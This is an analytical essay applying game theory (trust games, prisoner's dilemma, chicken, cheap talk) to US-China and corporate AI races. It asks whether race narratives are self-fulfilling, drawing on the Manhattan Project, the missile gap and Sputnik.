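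Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk makes mutual restraint almost certain if committed racers are rare enough, but they have to be very rare. In the example with 1% committed racers, their equations give a 63% chance that both sides refrain and a 24% chance that one side falsely signals restraint and arms alone. With 0.1%, the chance of mutual restraint rises to 85%. Both results are still far better than the arms race that is certain without talk. But another equilibrium always exists in which both sides ignore all messages, and a third party who wants a conflict can use talk to start the spiral.

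Historical examples show why how hostile a leader appears is a poor guide to intentions. Hitler signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not mean to keep, while Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

### Which game the AI race is

Talk cannot help if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when the race has this structure. In its model, two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a baseline country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared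 harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than the shared cost c, and a trust game if g is smaller. In the trust game, the threshold formula implies that a country should be cautious if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is at least g/c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, g is 16. A shared cost of 10 makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a shared cost of 20, a country should be cautious if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will be too. At 40, the threshold falls to 40%.

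Beliefs about timelines matter when Abraham and colleagues let the countries invest repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI each round. If the prize outweighs the danger but careful development earns more before AGI, believing that AGI is near makes restraint harder, because little time is left to collect those earnings. The effect reverses if the danger outweighs the prize but acceleration earns more before AGI, which is probably closer to the position of companies that sell AI products. For example, if the danger, c, exceeds the prize, g, by 4 and accelerating against a careful rival earns 1 extra per round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if AGI has more than a 20% chance of arriving in any given round.

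*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing while accepting two premises of those who favour it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On these premises, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres. Losing control of a system able to defeat a great power would also be deadly, and the people controlling it could overthrow their own government. A state faces these dangers even if it races alone, so Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, their name for a trust game.

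The paper's illustrative payoffs, in the order that its argument requires, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine, which supports the paper's claim that states could cooperate even with quite imperfect verification. But another example in the same paper requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The examples differ because racing alone is very dangerous in the first and only moderately dangerous in the second.

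Katzke and Futerman also argue that states need less trust as mutual caution becomes more attractive relative to mutual racing. This doesn't always follow. Adding 10 to both R and T in the earlier example makes mutual caution much more attractive than mutual racing, but the threshold stays at two thirds because racing alone becomes more attractive by the same amount.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates how likely doom must be for the race to change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. Whoever builds it either controls it and wins, or fails and dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes once the risk of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival.

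Just past the crossover, an agreement requires almost complete trust. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government needs 90% confidence in its rival when the risk of doom is 11%, and 44% when the risk is 20%. The fear of losing also matters more than one would expect from the crossover. If the government thinks losing would be as bad as doom, the confidence it needs at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 80%.

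*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows one side to be ahead. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. The difference reflects a 15% risk of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers. The model produces four "strategic worlds". Both states race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, and in Subversion, a leader pauses while a laggard races to overtake it.

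Which world the states are in depends mainly on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and small leads matter a lot, then under the model's formulas they are in Preemption until the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. They are then in Trust until it reaches about 8.9 times that value. Beyond that point, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. Subversion requires a sizeable gap. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and a harm of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does.

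The table gives the confidence each model requires when the two sides are equally capable. The RAND and blog-post rows use the illustrative payoffs above.

| Model | Measure of danger | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Shared cost | 10: no confidence is enough | 20: 80% | 40: 40% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Risk of doom | 5%: no confidence is enough | 11%: 90% | 20%: 44% |
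| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Cost of losing control | 1: no confidence is enough | 2: 79% | 5: 20% |

In all of these models, rivals need less trust in each other to act cautiously when the danger is greater. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds a similar pattern. In its model, a one-shot race between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, but adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

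*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because the risk appears in both sides' payoffs and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. But the risk cancels only if it is the same whether or not a side holds back. In the RAND model, this is true once the rival has accelerated, because both countries will suffer the shared harm anyway, but not when the rival is careful, because the country's own acceleration would then create the danger. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely.

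None of these models includes a government that is wrong about its rival. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and they leave incomplete information and differing perceptions to future work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also leaves out beliefs about the danger, although it acknowledges that states act on perceptions. As evidence that governments increasingly see the danger, it cites open letters, American opinion polls, an American executive order, and international summits and safety institutes. These provide little evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, or of what American leaders think Chinese leaders believe.

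If two governments judge the danger differently, they may be playing different games. In the RAND example, a country that puts the shared cost at 40 is in a trust game. If its rival puts the cost at 10, the rival will accelerate regardless of what it expects the first country to do. The first country is then right to expect acceleration, and correcting the rival's view of the danger would be more useful than correcting the first country's expectations.

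### Whether rivals answer caution with caution

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, they find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which makes the race safer and can leave all the firms better off.

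The same model shows why a firm may not act on this. Above a critical number of firms, each would keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe caused by anyone would hit every firm, so a firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could also explain why executives ask for regulation while they race, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them.

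Firms only sometimes benefit from such commitments, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, making one can leave a leader worse off. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, and the leader wins with a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader instead commits to 0.9, the laggard can raise its own safety level to just under 0.7 and still overtake. This halves the risk to 30%, but the leader loses the race and its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.35, so it has no selfish reason to make the commitment.

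In other conflicts, caution invites aggression. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that one side's aggression encourages the other's if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, each side has more reason to be aggressive when it expects the other to hold back. Their model is of bargaining rather than an AI race, but it gives reason to doubt that great danger always leads rivals to match each other's restraint.

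The simplest game of the second kind is chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other and would each rather swerve than crash. Let T be 11, R be 10, S be 4 and P be 0, so that mutual racing is the worst outcome. Caution is now the better choice for a developer only if the chance that its rival is cautious is below 80%. A developer that estimates this chance at 70% will be cautious, but will race if it learns that the true figure is 90%.

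Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, partly because they assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the shared cost in the earlier example is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, the game becomes chicken. An AI race could fit this model if two rushed projects are much more dangerous than one, for example because each might independently lose control of its system.

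### When a corrected belief raises safety

Developers more often worry that a rival will race than that it will be too careful, so the important case is a developer that learns its rival is more likely to be cautious than it thought. The effect depends on whether racing is better for the developer than caution when the rival is cautious, and whether it is better when the rival races.

| Game | Against a cautious rival | Against a racing rival | Effect of learning that caution is more likely |
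|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Caution is better | Racing is better | Can raise the safety level |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing is better | Racing is better | None |
| Safe Harmony | Caution is better | Caution is better | None |
| Chicken | Racing is better | Caution is better | Can lower the safety level |

Correcting an overly hostile view of a rival raises safety only in the trust game, and only if the new belief crosses the threshold. In chicken, safety rises when a developer learns that its rival is more likely to race than it had thought. Unlike evidence about the rival, evidence about the danger of AI can change the game itself. In the RAND example, persuading both countries that the shared cost is 20 rather than 10 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but they would still race unless each became at least 80% sure that the other would not.

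Even in a trust game, the effect of correcting a misperception depends on whether one or both rivals learn the truth. Suppose two states in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* are equally capable, the cost of losing control is 5, and the other settings are as before. Each wrongly thinks that the other would race against a cautious rival, so both race at a safety level of 0.85, and the risk of disaster is 15%. If only one learns the truth and pauses, the other still races and wins 82% of the time, so the risk falls only to about 12%. The state that paused is also worse off than if it had kept racing. Although it had misjudged what its rival wanted, it had correctly predicted that its rival would race. If both learn the truth, and each knows that the other has, both can pause and the risk in the model falls to zero.

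## How talk of a race could start one

The models so far take each side's expectations about its rival as given. People who worry about race narratives want to explain where those expectations come from. In their argument, someone claims that a rival country is racing, and the home government believes the claim and speeds up. The rival sees the speed-up, or hears the talk itself, and infers hostile aims. It then speeds up too, which makes the original claim look right.

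A claim starts a race this way only if each step leads to the next. If the home government's response, the rival's inference and the rival's response each had a 70% chance of following from the step before, a claim would start a race only about a third of the time. The talk can still do harm if the rival never reacts, because the home side may already have lowered its safety level at the second step.

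### From a narrative to a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative, the risks of an actual race, and the risks of someone winning it. A company that believes in a race may cut corners even if its supposed rival is doing nothing unusual. They conceded that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals for AI.

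*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, argues that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That may be true of the initial effect on safety, but whether the race is real matters to anyone who hopes to undo the damage. Correcting the home government's false belief could restore its precautions while the rival is still going slowly, but once the rival has sped up, the belief is no longer false.

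Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in *The most dangerous fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 Springer volume. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story, in which the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance. The strong version assumes, among other things, that AI can accelerate AI research and that the leader could then keep its lead indefinitely. He accepts that this might become true at some point, but he calls it a fiction that the two countries are already competing for that prize. If he is right, the narrative meets Merton's condition that the belief be false at first.

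Ó hÉigeartaigh also points out that people who disagree about superintelligence can support the same policies. Some want their country to reach AGI first and dominate, while others think this is fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. A foreign government would have trouble telling which belief was behind a policy, and might assume the more threatening one. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers within each country had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were.

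In her 2024 Palladium essay, *The AI arms race isn't inevitable*, Grace Werner points out that Chinese leaders can also hear the warnings about China that American AI companies and investors address to officials in Washington. If those leaders accepted that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, she argues, they would logically try either to catch up or to halt AI development altogether. She thinks they might even seize Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Seizing Taiwan would be a catastrophe, but it would not make the claim of an AI race true.

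Werner describes a feedback loop in which each side's efforts justify the other's. As evidence of Chinese reactions, she cites export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. These are better evidence of a reaction to American policy than to American talk. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips, which hurt Chinese companies regardless of what anyone in Washington said. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so China would probably have spent part of the money anyway.

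### Who gains from the first claim

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offered an explanation for why exaggerated claims about foreign threats are so common. A group that profits from military spending or expansion gets most of the benefit, while the cost is spread across all taxpayers. Such groups often know more about the supposed threat than anyone else, which makes their claims hard to check. They also trade favours, as in Germany before the First World War, where heavy industry got a battle fleet and landowners got tariffs on grain. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, and the coalition needed to claim that Germany was being encircled to justify the result. In Snyder's account, people who spread such stories can come to believe them.

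Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between these cases and lobbying by the American technology industry. They think some promoters of the race narrative believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. The home government may react the same way to both. But correcting the claim might change a sincere believer's mind, while a company with a contract at stake has little reason to change its position.

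Snyder's theory applies to China as well. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and some policy documents. One study it discusses argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The review also reports the view that similar talk in the United States contributes to this framing. However, it does not measure how much one country's rhetoric changed the other's policy.

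Officials can also see that a speaker has something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, cites a report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way, and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. An official came to see the warning as a sales pitch, so in that case the chain stopped at the second step. A claim is harder to discount when companies, think tanks and former officials all repeat it, because people relying on the same source can look like independent witnesses.

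### How a rival reads a speed-up

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, contrasted two accounts of how conflicts get worse in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One of them, the *spiral model*, describes a security dilemma between two sides that mainly want to be safe. The side that arms first knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes the rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's response as evidence of aggression. This mistaken second-order belief can keep a conflict going even if neither side has misjudged the other's weapons.

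In the *deterrence model*, one side really is aggressive and doubts the other's strength or resolve, so restraint or concessions that would calm a frightened rival embolden it. The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, and the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s is the usual example of failed deterrence. Jervis thought the right model depended on the adversary's intentions, and he recommended looking for policies whose consequences would be tolerable if one had misjudged those intentions.

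Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an argument similar to the deterrence model in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness. He agrees that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, and concludes that democracies should build a healthy lead to give themselves a margin for error. Werner thinks supporters of this strategy expect a decisive American lead to make China willing to negotiate. She warns that China may instead see the restrictions that preserve the lead as a threat to its existence.

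Aschenbrenner expects China to become competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet done so. His widely read essay, which predicted that it would and that the winner would take everything, might have helped draw the party's attention to AGI. Aschenbrenner could reply that Chinese leaders would eventually have noticed such a valuable technology anyway. The essay would then have affected only the timing, although even a year's delay might matter for safety research.

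Chinese commentators have heard the talk. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative in the West?* (2025), a column in the state-run Global Times, mocked Western warnings about Chinese AI as the latest instalment of an endless drama. Mockery in a state newspaper is weak evidence of whether anyone in the leadership felt threatened. Transformer reported a more telling anecdote from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the American government had published an AI plan that opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American talk could lower safety in China by weakening the cautious side of a domestic argument, even without changing what China's leaders believe about American aims.

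A sceptic could object, with good reason, that governments watch chips and models and pay little attention to speeches. A government that judged the United States only by its chip policy would have seen an inconsistent racer, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But hardware is often ambiguous. The same data centre could run chatbots or a military programme, and a rival is more likely to suspect a military programme if the president has said that whoever wins AI wins everything. Talk can also persuade a government to restrict exports or pay for computing power, and a rival can see those results even if it ignores the speeches.

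How far a spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a false alarm leads the home country to increase its effort by one unit, and each side responds to any increase by the other with one k times as large. If k is less than 1, the home country's total increase is 1/(1 − k²) and the rival's is k/(1 − k²). If k is 0.5, the increases are about 1.33 and 0.67 units, and the reactions mostly die out. If k is 0.9, they are about 5.3 and 4.7. If k is 1 or more, both sides keep increasing their effort until money or chips run out. A small reaction by China to American talk would therefore support only a weak version of the claim that talk causes a race.

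### When an alarm moves both sides

Baliga and Sjöström (2012) formalized the claim in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. They added a third party, such as an extremist politician or a lobby in one of the countries, to the kind of arming game they had studied earlier. The third party knows its own government's leanings, and it wants that government to be aggressive but the rival to hold back. Before the governments choose, it can send a public message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. They found that such a third party can make conflict more likely if each government wants to match the other's action.

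In a simplified example, some governments always race, some never do, and wary governments race only if they see at least a 40% chance that the other side will.

| Type of government | Chance that the home government is this type | Chance that the rival is this type |
|---|---|---|
| Always races | 10% | 10% |
| Wary | 20% | 50% |
| Never races | 70% | 40% |

Without the agitator, the home government has at most a 30% chance of racing, so a wary rival holds back. The rival then has only a 10% chance of racing, so a wary home government holds back too. The chance that both race is 1%.

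Suppose that the agitator raises the alarm only if the home government is wary. The alarm then tells the rival that the home government can be frightened into racing. A wary rival that expects the alarm to succeed will race too, which raises the rival's total chance of racing to 60%. That is enough to make the home government race. The overall chance that both sides race rises from 1% to 13%. The agitator has no reason to raise the alarm in other cases, because it would provoke the rival without changing what the home government does. Its silence doesn't fully reassure the rival, though, because the rival then puts the chance that the home government always races at 12.5%, up from 10%.

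Nobody in this example believes anything false. The alarm works because it reveals something true about the home government, and because each side knows the other has heard it. A secret briefing to one government would not have this effect. As in Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model of cheap talk, there is also an equilibrium in which both governments ignore the message.

The agitator must also raise the alarm selectively. If it did so regardless of the government's leanings, the rival would learn nothing, its estimate would stay below 40%, and both sides would behave as if there were no agitator. This makes the model harder to apply to AI companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the American AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. A rival can learn little about what the government will do from a message that a company attaches to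 everything it wants. It would learn much more from an unexpected statement by an official who had previously played down the race.

The result also depends on the game. In games like chicken, only a dovish agitator, not a hawkish one, can manipulate the governments, and its message makes its own government more cautious and the rival more aggressive. A peace campaign could then embolden the other side, as supporters of deterrence fear.

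### Beliefs, equilibria and stakes

Talk of a race, such as the claim that China had launched a secret AGI project, can change what a government believes about its rival. In the earlier trust game where a developer needs two-thirds confidence in its rival to hold back, a false report that lowers that confidence from 80% to 50% will make the developer race. Good intelligence about the rival could reverse this if the rival has not yet reacted.

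Talk can also determine which of two equilibria, mutual caution or a race, governments reach, even if it gives them no new information. Suppose that both governments prefer mutual caution and each knows this about the other. They could still end up racing if everyone publicly describes their relationship as a race, because each would then expect the other to race. The remedy would be an equally public reason to expect caution, such as a joint statement, if both governments had something to lose by breaking it. Better intelligence about the rival's laboratories would not help. Babic and Wong (2026), who liken the rivalry to a stag hunt, recommend that the two countries improve relations and seek common ground instead of trying to win whatever the consequences.

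Third, talk of a race can change the perceived stakes by making second place look fatal or caution look like the greater risk. Situational Awareness says that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions. Hegseth's statement comes close to announcing a lower safety level.

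In the same trust game, suppose such talk lowers the perceived payoff of being cautious alone from 0 to −12. The confidence needed for caution rises from 67% to 89%, so a developer that is 80% sure its rival will be cautious now races, although its opinion of the rival hasn't changed. If the talk also makes racing alone look better than mutual caution, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Similarly, in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues with decisiveness at 4, two equally capable states choose full safety if enmity is 0.4 but a safety level of only 0.56 if it is 0.9. Correcting exaggerated beliefs about the stakes requires evidence about the technology and what a winner could do with it. An article from the Lowy Institute questions the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and argues that the United States also needs more electricity, a manufacturing revival and wider use of AI by companies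 and workers. If AI matters mainly through such things, a country can be a few months late in training the best model without losing everything.

### Whether they would race anyway

American companies were competing fiercely over AI before most of them talked about China. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. Their argument supports the view that the narrative about China is false, but it also suggests that dropping the narrative would do little to slow the companies.

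The narrative could still affect safety through regulation. Suppose that commercial pressure pushes a company's safety level down to 0.6, and that a proposed law would have required 0.8. If fear of China prevents the law from passing, safety is 0.2 lower than it would have been, even though the companies are competing no harder than before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in the United States use the arms-race framing to block regulation. This effect is domestic, however, and doesn't show that the rival will react.

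Advocates of racing often say that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that they make this claim more often than they argue that racing would be worthwhile even if it provoked China. If the claim is true, nothing China sees or hears from the United States affects its choice, so American talk of a race can't provoke it into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They argue that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, can influence whether an opponent races.

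There is also a cost to saying nothing. If the rival really is racing, a government that hears no warning may be unprepared. Let r be the probability that the rival is already racing, L the loss that a warning would prevent in that case, and K the cost of a needless race. If the rival is not racing, the warning starts a race with probability π. Warning people is then worthwhile if

rL > (1 − r)πK

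If L and K are equal and π is 30%, a warning is justified when the chance that the rival is racing exceeds about 23%. If a needless race does three times as much harm as being unprepared, the threshold rises to about 47%. Someone who thinks public warnings rarely provoke anyone should be more willing to give them. But a government can collect intelligence and make plans without announcing a race, which reduces the loss from public silence. This suits Jervis's advice well, because the government loses relatively little if the rival turns out to be peaceful.

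### Telling a prophecy from a forecast

Suppose the rival does speed up a few years after the first warnings. The order of events is little help in deciding whether the warnings were self-fulfilling or simply accurate, because they would come first in either case. Other evidence should differ between the two cases.

| Evidence | If the talk caused the race | If the warning was accurate | If commerce drove both sides |
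|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's plans before the warnings | No plan to race | A plan to race, or aims that would soon lead to one | Companies already investing for profit |
| What its acceleration follows | Foreign speeches, or policies that the talk produced | Its own timetable or technical progress | New products, customers and investment |
| Reasons given in its private records | Fear of the other country's aims | A wish for dominance, whatever the other country does | Sales, costs and competitors |
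| What happens if the talk and the resulting policies stop | It slows down, unless the race now sustains itself | It continues | It continues while the market grows |

The most useful evidence is about the rival's plans before the warnings. A claim about the present, such as Altman's in 2017, can be checked at the time by looking for the project's money, staff and computers. If they are not there, a project that appears five years later does not make the claim accurate. A prediction that China will race once it understands AGI is harder to test, since its author can say that China would have reached that understanding without the warnings. Testing it would require finding out what led China to that understanding.

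Talk of a race may explain only part of a rival's spending. If a government would have spent $60 billion on AI without any foreign talk of a race but in fact spent $100 billion, the talk would be responsible for 40% of the spending. Both those who predicted a race and those who blame such predictions for causing one could cite the total as evidence. The $60 billion is hard to estimate, but comparing the government's reactions to different events would help. If its spending rose after new export controls but not after equally alarming speeches, the controls probably mattered more than the talk, although the talk may have helped bring about the controls.

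Even a private Chinese memo that cited American speeches as the reason for a larger AI budget might not show that the speeches caused the increase. By Snyder's reasoning, a Chinese ministry has as much to gain from a foreign threat as an American company does, and its officials might quote the speeches to get money for a programme they already wanted. The evidence would be stronger if officials who had previously opposed the programme changed their minds and cited the speeches as their reason.

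## Past arms races run on wrong estimates

Governments have declassified many of their secret estimates of rivals in past arms races. Historians can now compare what each side believed with what the other was building, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### The German bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German one. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany seemed interested. German physicists did start research that year, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb was unlikely to arrive in time for the war, and the work shrank to a small reactor programme. Scientists on the Manhattan Project still thought they were in a close race with Germany.

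In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. Almost nobody on the Manhattan Project slowed down in response. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone, but his colleagues stayed. By then the project had built most of its vast plants, the United States was still at war with Japan, and some American leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

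Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". They describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, published after Roosevelt's death. Einstein regretted what he did in 1939, when knowing the truth might have delayed the project. By late 1944, there were other reasons to continue it.

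The Manhattan Project examined its worst risk before testing the bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. These showed that the danger was improbable, though some scientists worried until the test was over. The army, however, did not warn people living near the test site in New Mexico about the fallout. Germany had already surrendered, so competition with it could no longer explain the hurry, but President Harry Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the day after the test.

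### Two Soviet surprises

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one that August. In January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, although a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer had advised against it. In this case, learning the truth sped up the race. Whether the faster pace made the work less safe is less clear. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and fallout reached inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. But the bomb's designers had misjudged the physics, and might have done so at a slower pace too.

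The second surprise was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to first test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) later than it did. Wohlstetter (1974) points out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that they had discovered this mistake in secret earlier in 1957, but Sputnik made it public and turned it into a political issue. That December, the rocket for the first American attempt to launch a satellite in reply blew up on its pad, on the complete rocket's first flight.

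Wohlstetter thinks officials overestimated Soviet missiles at that time partly because they had underestimated them before. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) similarly blames the error on the impression that Soviet missile and space launches made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency had an interest in spreading the blame, but its own estimates did change in this way.

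### The missile gap

In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, while the CIA forecast 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. This was only talk, but *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the agency's analysts were still accepting the claim as fact that June.

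In August 1959, a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had made only 25 test launches, when the panel had expected 30 to 40. The experts correctly concluded that this was not a crash programme, but they still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, because they assumed it would deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing. Soviet leaders had instead decided to build only a few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for a better one.

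The table compares the forecasts that American agencies completed in February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies later confirmed. Both sets of figures come from Parkinson and Potter.

| Forecast or count | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
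| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The dispute was partly about intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while most other agencies thought it would settle for less. Analysts examined about 95 possible launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The CIA calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the search had missed them.

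By August 1960, the agencies disagreed so much that they attached 36 dissenting footnotes to a single estimate. Parkinson and Potter observe that the footnotes supported each service's short-term interests. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, forecast 700 Soviet ones by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Snyder's theory of threat inflation would predict this. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had made separate estimates.

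Efforts to find the truth also harmed diplomacy. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was looking for missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. Satellites began to provide photographs that August, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still insisted there were about 50. The Soviet Union had about 4 that year, and the United States had about 40.

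The same estimate, however, gave the Soviet Union 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could hit Europe. Wohlstetter argues that Americans underestimated these missiles by about as much as they overestimated ICBMs, because they assumed their own country was the main target. A 2026 Foreign Policy article, summarised by Minval, warns that Washington is again measuring the wrong thing by focusing on China's most advanced AI models.

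Correcting the estimate did not undo the American build-up. President John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up the Minuteman ICBM and Polaris submarine programmes in early 1961, and his administration kept to those plans after the gap had vanished. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that planners must assume "a worst plausible case". By then, the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 submarine-based ones.

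McNamara defended the build-up as a hedge, because Soviet factories could have produced many more missiles. He admitted that the United States would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But most of the American missiles did not yet exist in September 1961, so ignorance of Soviet strength can't be the whole explanation. Before Sputnik, President Dwight Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. The head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, wanted 10,000. One Pentagon adviser later said that the final number was 1,000 partly because it was a round number.

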